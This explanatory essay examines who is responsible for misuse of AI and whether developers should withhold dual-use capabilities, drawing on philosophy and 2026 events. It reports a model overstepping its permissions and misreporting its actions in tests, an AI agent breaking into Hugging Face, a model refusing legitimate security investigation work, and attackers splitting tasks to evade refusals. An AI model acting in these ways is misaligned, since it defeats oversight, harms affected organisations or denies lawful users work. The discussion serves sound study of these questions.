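# Who is responsible when AI is misused, and should developers build or withhold capabilities that could be misused?

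## What the dispute is about

AI systems that help people design drugs, secure software or edit photographs can also help people make poisons, break into computers or humiliate someone. People disagree about whether the user, the developer or the state that allowed the system onto the market is responsible for the harm. They also disagree about whether developers should decline to build certain capabilities, or keep them from most people. Opponents think that withholding capabilities does more harm than good, or that the choice isn't the developer's to make.

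In software security, defence and attack both begin with finding a flaw. Large programs usually contain flaws that their makers haven't noticed, which a defender can repair unless an intruder finds them first and uses them to break in. On 3 September 2026 the American company OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model can find previously unknown flaws and develop new ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems. It needs the right tools and access, but no person has to guide each step. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's own scheme for grading dangerous abilities. No earlier OpenAI model had reached that level.

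Suppose a university researcher works out a better way to train models to search code for flaws, and publishes it. She knows that intruders would want the method as much as defenders would, but she doesn't know who will read the paper, and she controls only what she puts in it. A developer (the organisation that trains an AI model) then uses the method. It can test the model before any outsider uses it, so it knows better than anyone how capable the model is, and it can still decide not to release it. The deployer, which offers the model to users in a product and is often the same company, sees accounts and requests, and can refuse a request or close an account. But a request to look for flaws in a file-sharing program may read the same whether it comes from the firm that maintains the program or from someone who plans to extort that firm's customers.

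The user knows what the model's help is for, and could prevent the harm by not doing it. A hospital that runs the file-sharing program, for example, might know nothing until an intruder locks its records. It could have installed a fix if the program's maker had found the flaw first, perhaps with the help of the same model, and issued one. Only the user knows the purpose, and a user who intends harm won't prevent it, so everyone who wants to prevent it has to guess at the purpose.

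Developers can foresee some misuses better than others. *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2012) points out that people often use technologies in ways the designers did not foresee, which makes it hard for designers to anticipate every outcome. That is a fair excuse for many inventions but a weak one for a model that finds security flaws, because break-ins are the most obvious misuse and OpenAI's rating shows that the company considered them. The developer still cannot foresee who will break in or which hospital they will target.

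A capability is something an AI system can do, whether or not anyone uses it for harm. Misuse is the intentional use of an AI system to cause harm. A capability is dual-use if it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends, though US export rules use the word more narrowly, for items with both commercial and military applications. In the broad sense, kitchen knives are dual-use too, so the label isn't very informative. Marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools, is more informative.

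### The stages at which a developer can withhold

Withholding covers any decision to keep a capability from some or all people, and it can happen at several points in a model's life.

The earliest option is not to build the capability at all. This is difficult in practice because general-purpose models pick up skills that nobody set out to teach them. A model that is good at repairing faulty code, for example, has largely learned to find the faults. Avoiding one capability may therefore mean not building the model. A milder option is to leave some material, such as worked instructions for attacks, out of the training data. This helps to the extent that the skill depends on that material, but it may also make the model less useful to defenders, who study the same attacks to stop them.

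A developer can delay the release of a model it has already built. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (August 2026) reported that OpenAI was holding Astra back and had voluntarily told the White House about the delay. Axios thought this might be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns. OpenAI released Astra about four weeks after the report. A delay like this gives people a limited time to prepare safeguards and repairs.

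The developer can also limit who gets access. Before the launch, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions would go first to a group of testers, then to more defenders through a programme named Daybreak Blue. Anthropic, a rival developer, also restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview. Limits can differ from user to user. Astra's system card, which describes the model's testing and safeguards, reports that OpenAI trained the model so that the company can make it refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk.

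Such limits depend on structured access, in which people use a model through a controlled service that can filter, log and refuse, and never receive the model itself. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters, run them and alter them. Once a developer has published the parameters, it cannot recall them, and the people who run the model can remove its refusals.

Finally, a researcher or developer can decline to publish how a capability works. This is the main form of withholding open to the university researcher in the example, who has no product to restrict. A company can sell wide access to a model while keeping the training method secret. In all these cases except the first two, somebody still has the capability.

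### Misuse and misbehaviour

Developers also hold models back for reasons other than misuse. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. According to *GPT-6.1 Astra Pulled Over Deceptive AI Behavior* (Cross, 2026), internal tests had shown the model acting deceptively, taking actions without the user's permission and failing to disclose accurately what it had done. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within its authorised scope and one of reporting its actions. The company had expected a large gain in handling tasks without human assistance, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*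 (Gangwar, 2026), and nobody is watching each step of such tasks.

No user in this story meant harm, and that changes which remedies make sense. Checking customers' identities, or releasing a model only to hospitals and banks, may do a good deal against an extortionist but does little for an honest customer whose own software agent exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. OpenAI's two Astra decisions fit this pattern. It released the model it had rated Critical for cyber capability, with restrictions on its users, and a few weeks later dropped the successor because of how that model behaved.

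The standard example of an accident in computing is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and overconfidence among the causes, and reports that investigators found it hard to blame any single person. When many people contribute to an outcome, it is difficult to say who was responsible for what, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. Misuse also involves many people, but one of them meant the harm. Much of the dispute is about whether to keep looking for others who are responsible once that person has been identified.

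### What "responsible" means

A fair amount of the trouble comes from the word "responsible," which has several meanings. In 1968 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used it in four senses in a story about a sea captain, which Deborah Johnson quotes in full in *Responsibility*. The captain got drunk every night of a voyage and lost his ship with everyone else aboard. He blamed the winter storms. Doctors judged him sane, a criminal court convicted him of negligence, and a civil court held him to account for the loss of life and property.

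Role responsibility is the set of duties that come with a position. The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety before anything went wrong. Causal responsibility means having brought something about. It doesn't require guilt, and the cause doesn't have to be a person, as in the captain's claim that the storms were responsible. Johnson adds the case of a driver who runs a stop sign because she has a heart attack. She causes the crash, but she may not be to blame for it.

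Liability responsibility is the obligation to pay, accept punishment or give an account. Even someone who did nothing wrong can have it. Under strict liability, for example, a company may have to pay for harm from a defective product even if it did everything possible to make the product safe. Capacity responsibility is the ability to understand and control one's own conduct. The doctors meant this kind of responsibility when they found the captain responsible for his actions.

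In the hospital case, the extortionist is responsible in the causal sense, has the capacity to understand what he was doing, and is liable in any court that can reach him. The model is at most one of the causes. The developer also contributed causally and plainly has the capacity to understand what it was doing, but people disagree about which duties belong to its role, and its liability depends on local law. "The developer is responsible for the break-in" can therefore be true in one sense and false in another, and two people can argue about it without noticing that they mean different things.

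On Johnson's account, blame typically requires three of these elements: the person had the capacity, failed to do what she ought to have done, and thereby caused a harm. She gives the example of a night guard at a bank who forgets to check a door, so that a burglar gets in and steals money. The burglar is an intervening agent, a person whose free choice comes between someone's earlier act and the harm. His choice doesn't clear the guard, because checking the door was her job. The developer's case is similar, with the large difference that people don't agree on a developer's duties as they do on a night guard's.

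Blaming a guard for a burglary does not excuse the burglar. As the philosopher John Ladd put it in a passage quoted in an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, one person's being responsible does not entail that others are not. The parties do not have to divide a fixed amount of responsibility among themselves. Compensation is closer to a fixed amount, since somebody has to pay a definite bill.

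### Answering afterwards and refraining beforehand

Some of Hart's senses of responsibility concern the past and others the future. Backward-looking responsibility means being answerable for harm that has happened, through blame, punishment or compensation. Forward-looking responsibility means having a duty to prevent future harm. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* describes the usual link between them with the example of a ship's captain, who has a duty to keep the ship safe and is therefore held responsible if it sinks. But the link doesn't always hold. A customer who slips and breaks a vase in a shop probably owes the owner something, although he did nothing blameworthy and could have avoided the risk only by staying out of the shop.

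A person's duty to prevent harm also depends on what she could know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a programmer who released an experimental computer worm, a program that copies itself, and lost control of it when it spread much faster than he expected. Worms were new then, so it is debatable whether he was negligent, but nobody would accept that excuse now. A developer's forward-looking duties may likewise grow as each kind of misuse becomes familiar.

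Most people in the dispute agree that humans, not machines, are responsible for the harm. Pope Leo XIV (2026) told AI researchers at the Vatican on 30 October 2026 that machines are tools and not persons, in an address published as *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*. The Pontifical Academy for Life organised the meeting, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, co-sponsored it, according to Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026). He warned that granting AI systems legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility and leaving injured people to confront "a faceless entity", in the English text reproduced in Marcus's *Report from the Vatican* (2026). He acknowledged that some people do propose rights or personhood for AI systems. People who blame only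 the user can accept that humans are responsible as readily as people who blame the developer.

Accounts of the Pope's position differ on which humans are responsible. The news agency AFP reported in *ローマ教皇、AIに法的人格や権利を与えるべきではないと主張「機械は人間ではない」* (2026) that Pope Leo wanted the people who developed AI systems to bear clear responsibility for the systems' actions. In that passage of the official text, Leo spoke only of "human responsibility". His encyclical of the same year, *Magnifica Humanitas*, is more specific. A passage printed in National Herald's *A valuable tool that requires vigilance* asks for clearly defined responsibility at every stage, from those who design and develop the systems to those who use them and rely on them for decisions, but it does not say how to divide responsibility among them.

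Leo, too, addressed responsibility both before and after harm occurs. He spoke of a responsibility to "guide, change and, when necessary, reject" applications of AI, which could justify not building something. He also asked for "appropriate remedies for any harm caused", which assumes that somebody did build it.

The common claim that the humans who build a system are responsible for it has the same ambiguity. If it means that developers are liable for harm, a developer can agree and carry on building, buying insurance, compensating victims and counting the payments as a cost of business. Similarly, a person who hires a car may agree to pay part of the repair bill for accidents that aren't his fault, and this doesn't imply that he was wrong to drive. Someone who thinks the claim is about preventing harm may conclude that the developer must withhold the flaw-finding model, since no payment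 restores a patient who died while the hospital's records were locked. But a duty to prevent harm can also be a reason to build the model, if defenders need it to find the flaws before intruders do. And a large enough bill for damages may stop a developer from building even if nobody thinks it has a duty to refrain.

The debate has three main positions. Some people hold that users are responsible for misuse, and that developers should remain free to build and release useful capabilities. Others hold that developers share responsibility for the misuse they could foresee, and so must sometimes withhold capabilities. A third group wants public authorities to set the limits, because they think neither users nor competing companies should decide how much risk everyone else bears.

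## The view that whoever uses the tool answers for the misuse

People who want the user alone to answer for misuse seldom write their case out as a formal argument. Put together from its better advocates, it goes something like this:

1. Someone who freely chooses to harm another person is responsible for that harm, whatever tool they use.
2. A general-purpose tool has no purpose of its own. Whether it does good or harm depends on what people do with it.
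3. The user knows the purpose. The maker usually doesn't, and often can't find out.
4. A maker who must prevent misuse without knowing the purpose can only weaken the tool or keep it from people, and most of those who lose by this have done nothing wrong.
5. Society has other ways to limit misuse. It can punish the people who commit it and strengthen the defences of the people they attack.
6. Therefore the user should answer for the misuse, and developers should stay free to build and release useful general capabilities.

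Since the user's guilt doesn't clear anyone else, most of the work lies in the reasons for leaving the developer out.

One reason is respect for users as free agents. A developer that has to answer for whatever its customers do will treat each of them as a potential criminal, when nearly all of them can obey the law without supervision. Another reason is that only the user can be sure what a request is for. The third is fairness to lawful users. If one customer in ten thousand wants help breaking into a computer, a model that refuses to look for security flaws also refuses the other 9,999, some of whom look after hospital computers.

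### Whether tools carry values

The value-neutrality thesis holds that tools have no moral character of their own. It is popular outside philosophy, but most philosophers of technology reject it, and explicit defences of it are rare. *Technology and Neutrality* (Heyndels, 2023) quotes the linguist Noam Chomsky as saying that a hammer doesn't care whether someone builds a house or crushes a skull with it. In *All Technology is Value-neutral, but Not Always Beneficial* (2014), the computer scientist Wayne Iba grants that people have often done harm with technology and concludes that critics should direct their criticism at the people.

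The best-known argument is in Joseph Pitt's *"Guns Don't Kill, People Kill"* (2014). Pitt defines a value as someone's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which motivates action. He argues that if an artefact contained a value in any interesting sense, we should be able to find it there. He imagines the drawings for a road bridge and asks his opponents to point to the value. They can point to the number giving the bridge's height, but the drawings are full of numbers. He also asks whose values an object is supposed to contain, since a university's football stadium might mean prestige to its president and a career to a player. Engineers do weigh cost against safety, but all human decisions involve values, so Pitt considers the claim trivial in that sense. He also suspects that talk of values in machines gives people an excuse for acts they chose to commit. He writes that "You can't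 blame the machine", in a passage quoted in Boaz Miller's *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*.

Pitt's bridge example comes from Langdon Winner's *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). Winner described some two hundred overpasses on Long Island, New York, some with as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb. In Winner's account, the planner Robert Moses had them built low to keep out twelve-foot buses, and so keep poor and Black passengers from reaching his beach. Historians have since disputed the story. Winner also described how, in the 1880s, the manufacturer Cyrus McCormick II put an estimated $500,000 worth of moulding machines into his Chicago foundry. The machines made worse castings at a higher cost, and he abandoned them after three years, but by then they had let him replace the skilled men who organised the union. Anyone who asked only whether the foundry used the machines well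 or badly would have missed that their purpose was to replace these men.

Winner's argument does not require a bad actor either. Researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester that cut costs by five to seven dollars a ton. Each machine cost more than $50,000, which only large growers could afford. The number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s an estimated 32,000 jobs had disappeared. Nobody had planned this outcome or misused a harvester. Andrew Feenberg similarly argues in *On Guns and other Devices* that a society where guns circulate freely differs from one that strictly controls them, whatever any single owner does.

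Miller tries to answer Pitt's challenge to show him the values in artefacts by proposing a test. An artefact embodies a value if it performs a value-laden function, needs certain physical features to perform it well, and has those features for no other good reason. High bars that divide a city bench into seats pass the test, because they keep homeless people from lying down. Miller thinks this result isn't trivial, because objects outlast the decisions behind them. Moses's bridges stayed the same height even though opinion about segregation changed enormously after he built them. He says the view that tools are neutral can also excuse people, since arms dealers escape blame by claiming to supply neutral tools.

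Heyndels agrees that Pitt is wrong but thinks Miller overlooks Pitt's main mistake, which is to describe an artefact as though it were only a physical object. Nobody can say what a bench or a dike is without saying what it does, and historians and sociologists find out what things do by ordinary research. Sometimes an artefact has a function nobody intended, as with a camera that tracked a white woman's face but not a black man's.

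I take the bench to be enough against Pitt's claim that artefacts can never carry values.

The more modest claim that some artefacts are neutral survives. Heyndels points out that critics of neutrality can accept it, because they need only some artefacts to be value-laden. Under Miller's test, a flaw-finding model would probably be neutral with regard to burglary, because the skill has another good justification, repair. An app whose only function is to undress people in photographs would not be neutral.

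Whether a tool is neutral also settles less about responsibility than people on either side tend to assume. A crowbar is neutral, but a shopkeeper does wrong by selling one to a man who has just said which house he means to rob. Miller considers a defence of Pitt on which engineers could refuse to build a neutral thing because they expect people to use it for evil. He replies that expected misuse is a weaker reason to refuse than an evil built into the thing, since the engineers would have to weigh the misuse against the good uses. The dispute over dual-use AI is mostly about how to weigh them. Pitt is right that people, not machines, should answer for harm, but those people can include the makers.

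### Bridgman's case for the scientist

In October 1945, the Harvard physicist Percy Bridgman said that responsibility for the atomic bomb fell on "the government and people who called for its creation", and not on the scientist, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Prof. Bridgman Asks Agreement on Bomb* (1945). On this view, those who ordered the bomb are responsible, as well as anyone who might drop it. Bridgman also opposed withholding knowledge about the bomb, because he thought secrecy would foster dangerous ill will, and wanted an international group to take control of the bomb itself.

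Bridgman gave his reasons in "Scientists and Social Responsibility", a talk that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* printed in 1948. In *Bridgman and the Normative Independence of Science*, Jalloh (2024) sets them out alongside Bridgman's other writings. Bridgman held that understanding nature takes everything a person has, so a scientist can "accept no handicaps". He argued that science requires the freedom to follow a question wherever it leads, and that scientists lose this freedom if they must answer for every later use of a discovery. He had a low opinion of the guilt some colleagues professed, and told *Time* that if anybody should feel guilty, it was God, who "put the facts there".

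According to Jalloh, the philosopher Heather Douglas finds two arguments here. One is that knowledge is worth any sacrifice, which hardly anyone would accept. The other is that making scientists answer for results would damage science too much, given how valuable discovery is. Jalloh prefers a third reading, in which a person's duties *as a scientist* come only from science, though the same person may have other duties as a citizen.

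Douglas (2003), in *The moral responsibilities of scientists*, replies that scientists are not exempt from the moral responsibilities that everyone has. For example, before the first test of an atomic bomb, physicists worried that it might set fire to the atmosphere, and it would have been odd for them to treat that risk as someone else's responsibility.

In March 1946, Bridgman wrote to the physicist Hans Bethe about the coming bomb tests at Bikini Atoll, concerned that scientists might not have done everything possible to make sure the ocean wouldn't explode. He was mainly worried that the public might suppress science if it later learned of the gamble. The explosion itself worried him less, because it "would not very much affect a world of dead men". He had also volunteered for war work, and his high-pressure experiments contributed to the design of the type of bomb that destroyed Nagasaki.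 Jalloh thinks Bridgman was consistent, because he let scientists take on responsibilities by choice and objected when others imposed them.

The same issue of the *Bulletin* carried *Physics in the Contemporary World* (Oppenheimer, 1948), a lecture by J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the bomb. People remember the lecture for his remark that "the physicists have known sin", but they less often notice how much he conceded to Bridgman. He said that no scientist can hope to work out what his research will eventually do for other people, and that any responsibility scientists assume for the results will be modest and ineffective.

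That is plausible for much early research, and it partly excuses the university researcher with her new training method. It is a much weaker excuse for a company that has tested a finished model and found that it can break into well-protected systems. Bridgman was defending the freedom to inquire, and selling access to a product is a different activity, even if the same people do both.

### Regulating the blender and not the motor

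Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, turned the idea into advice for legislators. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, he compared a technology to an electric motor, which has many uses, and an application to something built with the motor for a particular purpose, such as a blender or an electric car. Regulators can examine a blender and decide what would make it safe, but they can't do this for a motor because they don't know what it will drive.

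Ng criticized a proposal to judge the risk of AI models by size, measured by the computation that went into them. He compared this with regulating motors by horsepower. A 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but either could run the equipment in a laboratory that makes a biological weapon, so it makes sense to regulate the weapon rather than the motor.

In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, Ng (2024) opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers liable for some catastrophic misuse. He argued that if motor makers had to pay whenever somebody used a motor for harm, they would close down or make motors too weak to be useful. There would be fewer guided bombs, but also no blenders or dialysis machines. No one knows how to build a motor or a model that can't cause harm. Refusals don't solve the problem, since people regularly get around them, even in closed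 models.

Ng does support some regulation. In an article for TIME, he welcomed a bill against non-consensual sexual deepfakes and federal action against fake product reviews, both of which target a particular harmful use. He also told the Senate that duties should grow with an application's reach, so a company whose chatbot has 100 million users should be more open than a project testing on 100. Deployers therefore have obligations in his view, and most large developers are also deployers.

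### What a model cannot know

Ng cited Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, for the principle that safety belongs to applications. Their own argument, in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), is more careful and rests on the information a model lacks. For example, a phishing email, which tries to trick someone into opening a harmful link, may say only that a project is due and the details are behind the link. The harm is in the linked web page, which the criminal never shows the model, so the model could refuse to write such emails only by refusing to write emails at all.

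They find the same pattern with bioterrorism and propaganda. Most questions that a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask are about ordinary biology, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering questions to be certain of never helping him. A propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context himself. Stricter models refuse innocent requests in these cases and still answer harmful ones that look innocent.

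Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions. Sexual images of children are wrong whatever anyone plans to do with them, so a model needs no context to refuse. They first listed non-consensual sexual images of adults as another exception, but withdrew it when a reader pointed out that the model can't determine whether the person pictured agreed. A developer can still block all nude images, and they consider this worthwhile because lawful users lose fairly little, whereas blocking all emails would be an enormous loss. So the argument that a model lacks context doesn't rule out withholding a capability, but the loss to lawful users depends on which capability is withheld.

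The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe argued in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024) that their title was too sweeping. Depending on the case, a safety measure may belong in the model, in the surrounding system, or in the setting where people use it. Given the exceptions, the disagreement is partly about emphasis.

A developer may also have much more information about a user's purpose than its model does. Narayanan and Kapoor think detecting misuse afterwards is far easier than building refusals into a model, because an analyst can look at hundreds of requests from one account and sometimes at the resulting attack. A company may therefore be able to recognise an extortionist from a series of requests even if it couldn't from the first. This is an advantage of structured access, and it weakens the claim that only the user knows the purpose.

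### Punishment and downstream defences

On this view, because users are responsible for misuse, legislators should forbid harmful uses, and police and courts should pursue the people who commit them. Everyone else should put most of their effort into defences at the point of attack. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of phishing, where the best protection is software that scans incoming mail and blocks known malicious sites, which works whether a person or a model wrote the message. They would keep testing models for dangerous abilities, mainly to give defenders early warning, and would require anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to monitor and report misuse.

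On security flaws, Ng went further and expected defenders to win. He told the Senate that if flaws become easier to find, the advantage goes to whoever can repair them. He thought the main danger was unequal resources, such as a state using advanced AI against a regional bank that has nothing comparable. His remedy was to give the bank better tools, which is an argument for making the capability more widely available.

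Punishing misusers and building defences both have limits. Punishment deters only people whom a court can reach, and an extortionist may deliberately live outside its jurisdiction. Defences take money and effort, often from people who are neither the developer nor the user. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that everybody has to learn new ways to judge what is real, because any picture might now be AI-generated. They conclude that developers should morally bear some of the cost of harmful uses, since they profit from the good ones, though they saw no legal tool to make them do so. That conclusion is far from the view that only the user is responsible. The burden on third parties also complicates the appeal to fairness, since a hospital that must buy better defences has done nothing wrong either.

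### How far a model resembles a motor

These arguments date from 2023 and 2024, when models could do less on their own. The comparison with a motor still holds in some respects. Motors and general models have far more good uses than bad ones, their makers can't list the uses in advance, and size alone is a crude guide to how dangerous either is.

The comparison is weaker when the model carries out the harmful task. A motor contributes some rotation to a guided bomb, but somebody else has to supply the explosive, the guidance and the knowledge of how to assemble them. This work turns a technology into an application in Ng's sense. A model such as GPT-6 Astra leaves the user much less to add, and a paragraph of instructions may be enough. A regulator then has no separate product, such as the blender, to inspect before anyone uses it.

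Ng made a related assumption about biological weapons. He told the Senate that a chatbot can give sensible advice on winning an Olympic medal, but that winning one remains very hard. The strength of this argument depends on how much remains to be done after the advice, which varies by task. Making a pathogen still requires laboratory work, but hacking can be done entirely on computers, where a model can do most of the work itself.

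Critics of the neutrality thesis note that autonomous weapons can kill people by themselves, according to an essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. But a model's independence doesn't reduce the guilt of the user who misuses it. He chose the hospital and wanted the ransom, and the model didn't make him do it any more than a gun would have. Its independence does bring the developer closer to the harm, because the developer's own product performs the break-in.

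Motor makers also cannot see what happens to a motor once they have sold it. A developer that offers structured access can still step in when the harm occurs. In this respect it is more like a firm that hires out an excavator with a driver, who might reasonably ask whether the customer has the right to demolish a wall. A developer that publishes an open-weight model chooses to put itself in the motor maker's position.

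The argument about context also depends on how independently the model acts. The phishing example supports it because the model writes one email and sees nothing else. Narayanan and Kapoor also imagined a system that could automate a whole attack by searching social media, writing the email, taking over the account, copying out the data and hiding the traces. Such a system has most of the context that the email-writing model lacks, though it may still not know whether the target's owner has authorised the attack as a security test. An attacker can conceal the purpose by splitting the job into innocent-looking pieces and spreading them over several accounts. But then he has to plan the attack and join the pieces together himself, which is much of the work he wanted the model to do.

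## The view that those who build share responsibility for foreseeable misuse

On this view, a developer who can foresee a misuse and could reasonably prevent it bears part of the responsibility for it. This doesn't reduce the user's responsibility. Supporters and opponents agree that an extortionist who locks a hospital's records is fully to blame, but supporters hold that his guilt doesn't excuse the developer, just as a burglar's guilt doesn't excuse the night guard.

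A developer's good intentions don't settle whether they share responsibility for misuse. In *When Intent Isn't Enough* (May 2026), the bioethicist Bryn Williams-Jones criticised the habit of judging research by the researchers' intentions. The people who built digital contact tracing during the Covid-19 pandemic wanted to protect public health, but their tools still raised concerns about long-term surveillance. Williams-Jones would rather ask who is in a position to notice a risk, and what they are able and willing to do about it.

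The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells a case from the computer ethicist Donald Gotterbarn. A programmer wrote software to raise and lower an X-ray device on a pole, but never considered that a patient might be in the way. A technician later set the device to tabletop height, not realising that a patient was still underneath, and it crushed the patient to death. Gotterbarn complains that programmers think only of backward-looking responsibility and neglect the forward-looking kind.

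That death was an accident. It takes more to show that a developer shares the responsibility for harm that somebody else intended.

### Five conditions

A developer's responsibility for misuse depends on whether it contributed causally, whether it could foresee the misuse, whether it could have prevented it, how burdensome prevention would have been, and how grave the harm was. Negligence law weighs similar factors. These factors don't always occur together, as three products show: an editor that alters photographs, a security agent that finds flaws and breaks into systems by itself, and a chemistry model that proposes new molecules to drug companies.

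**Causal contribution.** A developer usually counts as a cause of harm if the harm would not have happened without the developer's act. As the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2017) points out in *Designing Responsibility*, this makes the developer only one cause among many. Whether the user's free choice cancels the developer's contribution is a separate dispute. The security agent may contribute nearly everything. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) cites JadePuffer, in July 2026, as the first documented ransomware operation that a language model performed entirely. An editor that undresses someone in a photograph also performs most of the steps, since the user only has to send the picture. The chemistry model contributes a design, but somebody still has to make the substance.

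**Foreseeability.** Nobody can foresee which hospital an extortionist will choose, but Thompson argues that executives who plead ignorance need only have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. By that standard, the misuses of the editor and the security agent are obviously foreseeable. The chemistry model's misuse was perhaps less so until 2022, when researchers at a drug discovery firm used their own generative model to design 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours. A chemistry developer can hardly claim to be surprised by such misuse now. *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility* (Trusilo and Danks, 2024) cites the demonstration as evidence of what people could do with such models.

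**Power to prevent.** A company that runs the image editor as an online service can block nude pictures for everyone. One that runs the security agent can monitor accounts and close them. A developer that has published a model's weights can do neither, but it chose to give up that power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the parallel case of a drunk driver, who may be unable to control the car when it crashes but chose to drink. So an open-weight developer should be judged on its decision to publish. The chemistry developer has less power than the others even if it keeps its model private, because other people control the laboratory and the ingredients.

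Some precautions against misuse burden lawful users much more than others. A ban on nude images burdens them little, as Narayanan and Kapoor argued, but refusing security work can hinder them a great deal. After an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, Hugging Face wanted to use Anthropic's model Opus to investigate. According to Happe and colleagues, Opus refused because of its cybersecurity safeguards, and Hugging Face turned to an open-weight model. Deleting what the chemistry model has learned about toxicity would be a bad precaution, since drug designers need to know which molecules are poisonous so they can avoid them. Checking who the customers are would interfere less with drug design.

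**Gravity.** The worse the possible harm, the more a developer should be ready to spend on preventing it. Williams-Jones likewise wants stronger oversight or constraint for greater risks. A new poison might kill many people, which could justify expensive precautions even if few users would try to make one. A faked nude picture usually injures one person, but a precaution may still be justified because it is cheap and the misuse is easy.

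Together, these conditions make the image editor the simplest case, although its worst misuse is the least deadly. A company that sells one without a filter has little defence. The security agent is the hardest case, because the harm is serious and foreseeable, but refusing would also hurt people who defend the victims. For the chemistry model, much depends on how far a design takes someone towards a usable poison.

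### Which precautions count

Trusilo and Danks developed the argument from foreseeability for civilian AI that soldiers, militias or propagandists may use in conflict. They left out systems designed for security purposes. One of their examples is Palantir's demonstration of a battlefield assistant that used an open-source language model from EleutherAI. They found no evidence that EleutherAI had designed the model for this kind of use.

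The argument begins with an imaginary machine that kills a random person whenever you take ten breaths in exactly 50.17 seconds. If you have never heard of the machine, you may cause a death by breathing, but you aren't morally responsible for it. Someone who throws a rock at another person's head is responsible for the harm, even if he refuses to think about where the rock will land. Responsibility depends on what a person could reasonably have foreseen, whether or not they did foresee it.

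Trusilo and Danks don't define "reasonably" precisely. They think they don't need to, because people will so clearly use nearly any civilian AI system in conflict. But people also use lorries and boots in conflict, so a prediction that broad is little help to a particular developer deciding what to do. Writing about the Gulf oil spill, Thompson notes that environmental harm in general may be impossible to trace to anyone, so he suggests asking something narrower, such as who skipped the usual safety precautions in drilling the well. For a security agent, a similar question might be whether the developer could foresee that customers would use the agent for extortion, and what the developer did about that.

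The responsibility that Trusilo and Danks assign is provisional, and developers can reduce or even eliminate it by taking precautions. They propose three:

- **Testing with different kinds of users.** Panels of non-experts and panels of experts use the system, and the developer compares how they do. College students and experienced commanders might each plan a military operation, for example. The aim is to find out how much the system adds to what an untrained person can do.
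- **Watermarks.** The developer hides a signal in the model's weights and another in its outputs, so that investigators can trace either back to it. Trusilo and Danks knew of no existing watermark of the first sort, but saw no technical obstacle to one that would survive later changes to the model.
- **Monitoring and reporting.** Companies watch for conflict-related use, and a government-led clearinghouse collects reports and shares what companies learn.

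In one example, activists notice AI-generated propaganda meant to discredit an election and report it to the clearinghouse. A company recognises its own hidden watermark in the propaganda and realises somebody has adapted its model. The company restricts access to the model or changes it, adds the case to its tests, and tells other developers how to test for it.

This works if the propagandist depends on the company's service. If he has downloaded the weights, the company finds out that it supplied the tool but can do nothing about his copy. Testing alone can't eliminate responsibility either. A developer that learns from its tests that students can now plan attacks, and then releases the model unchanged, is in a worse position than before, because it can no longer say it didn't know. Precautions should count in a developer's favour to the extent that they make harm less likely. Trusilo and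 Danks also dismiss privacy objections to monitoring too quickly. They treat these objections as an attempt to avoid responsibility, because almost every company already commercialises its users' data, but a user may reasonably object to both the monitoring and the commercial use.

### Floridi's full responsibility by default

The philosopher Luciano Floridi (2016), in *Faultless responsibility*, goes much further. He considers harm that nobody intended and for which nobody can be blamed in the ordinary way, because it results from a combination of acts that are harmless in themselves. He proposes tracing the harm back to everyone who helped cause it and, by default, holding each of them responsible for all of it rather than a share, whatever they intended. Anyone can then try to show why the default shouldn't apply to them.

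Floridi illustrates this with two Dutch court cases. Traffic rules in the Netherlands let two cyclists ride side by side, but not three. In 1948 the Supreme Court held all three cyclists riding abreast entirely responsible, including the two who had been riding lawfully until the third joined them, because any of them could easily have put things right. Boats on the river Merwede were allowed to moor up to three abreast. In a 1931 case where a fourth had tied up alongside, the court ruled that only the fourth was responsible, since the others would have found it much harder to move.

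The rulings differ because only the cyclist has the power to prevent the harm, so that power can override the default. A developer that runs its model as a service is like the cyclist because it can still act to prevent misuse. A developer whose weights are already public is more like the moored boat, but its inability to act is a weak excuse if it released the weights itself.

Floridi's approach fits misuse somewhat awkwardly, because extortion isn't harmless in itself. Happe and colleagues still apply it to security tools. They say that the user ordinarily bears primary responsibility, but that this approach could extend full responsibility to the developers and researchers behind the tool. Floridi allows that people who misbehave remain individually responsible, but a rule that starts by treating the extortionist and the programmer alike depends mostly on exceptions to distinguish them.

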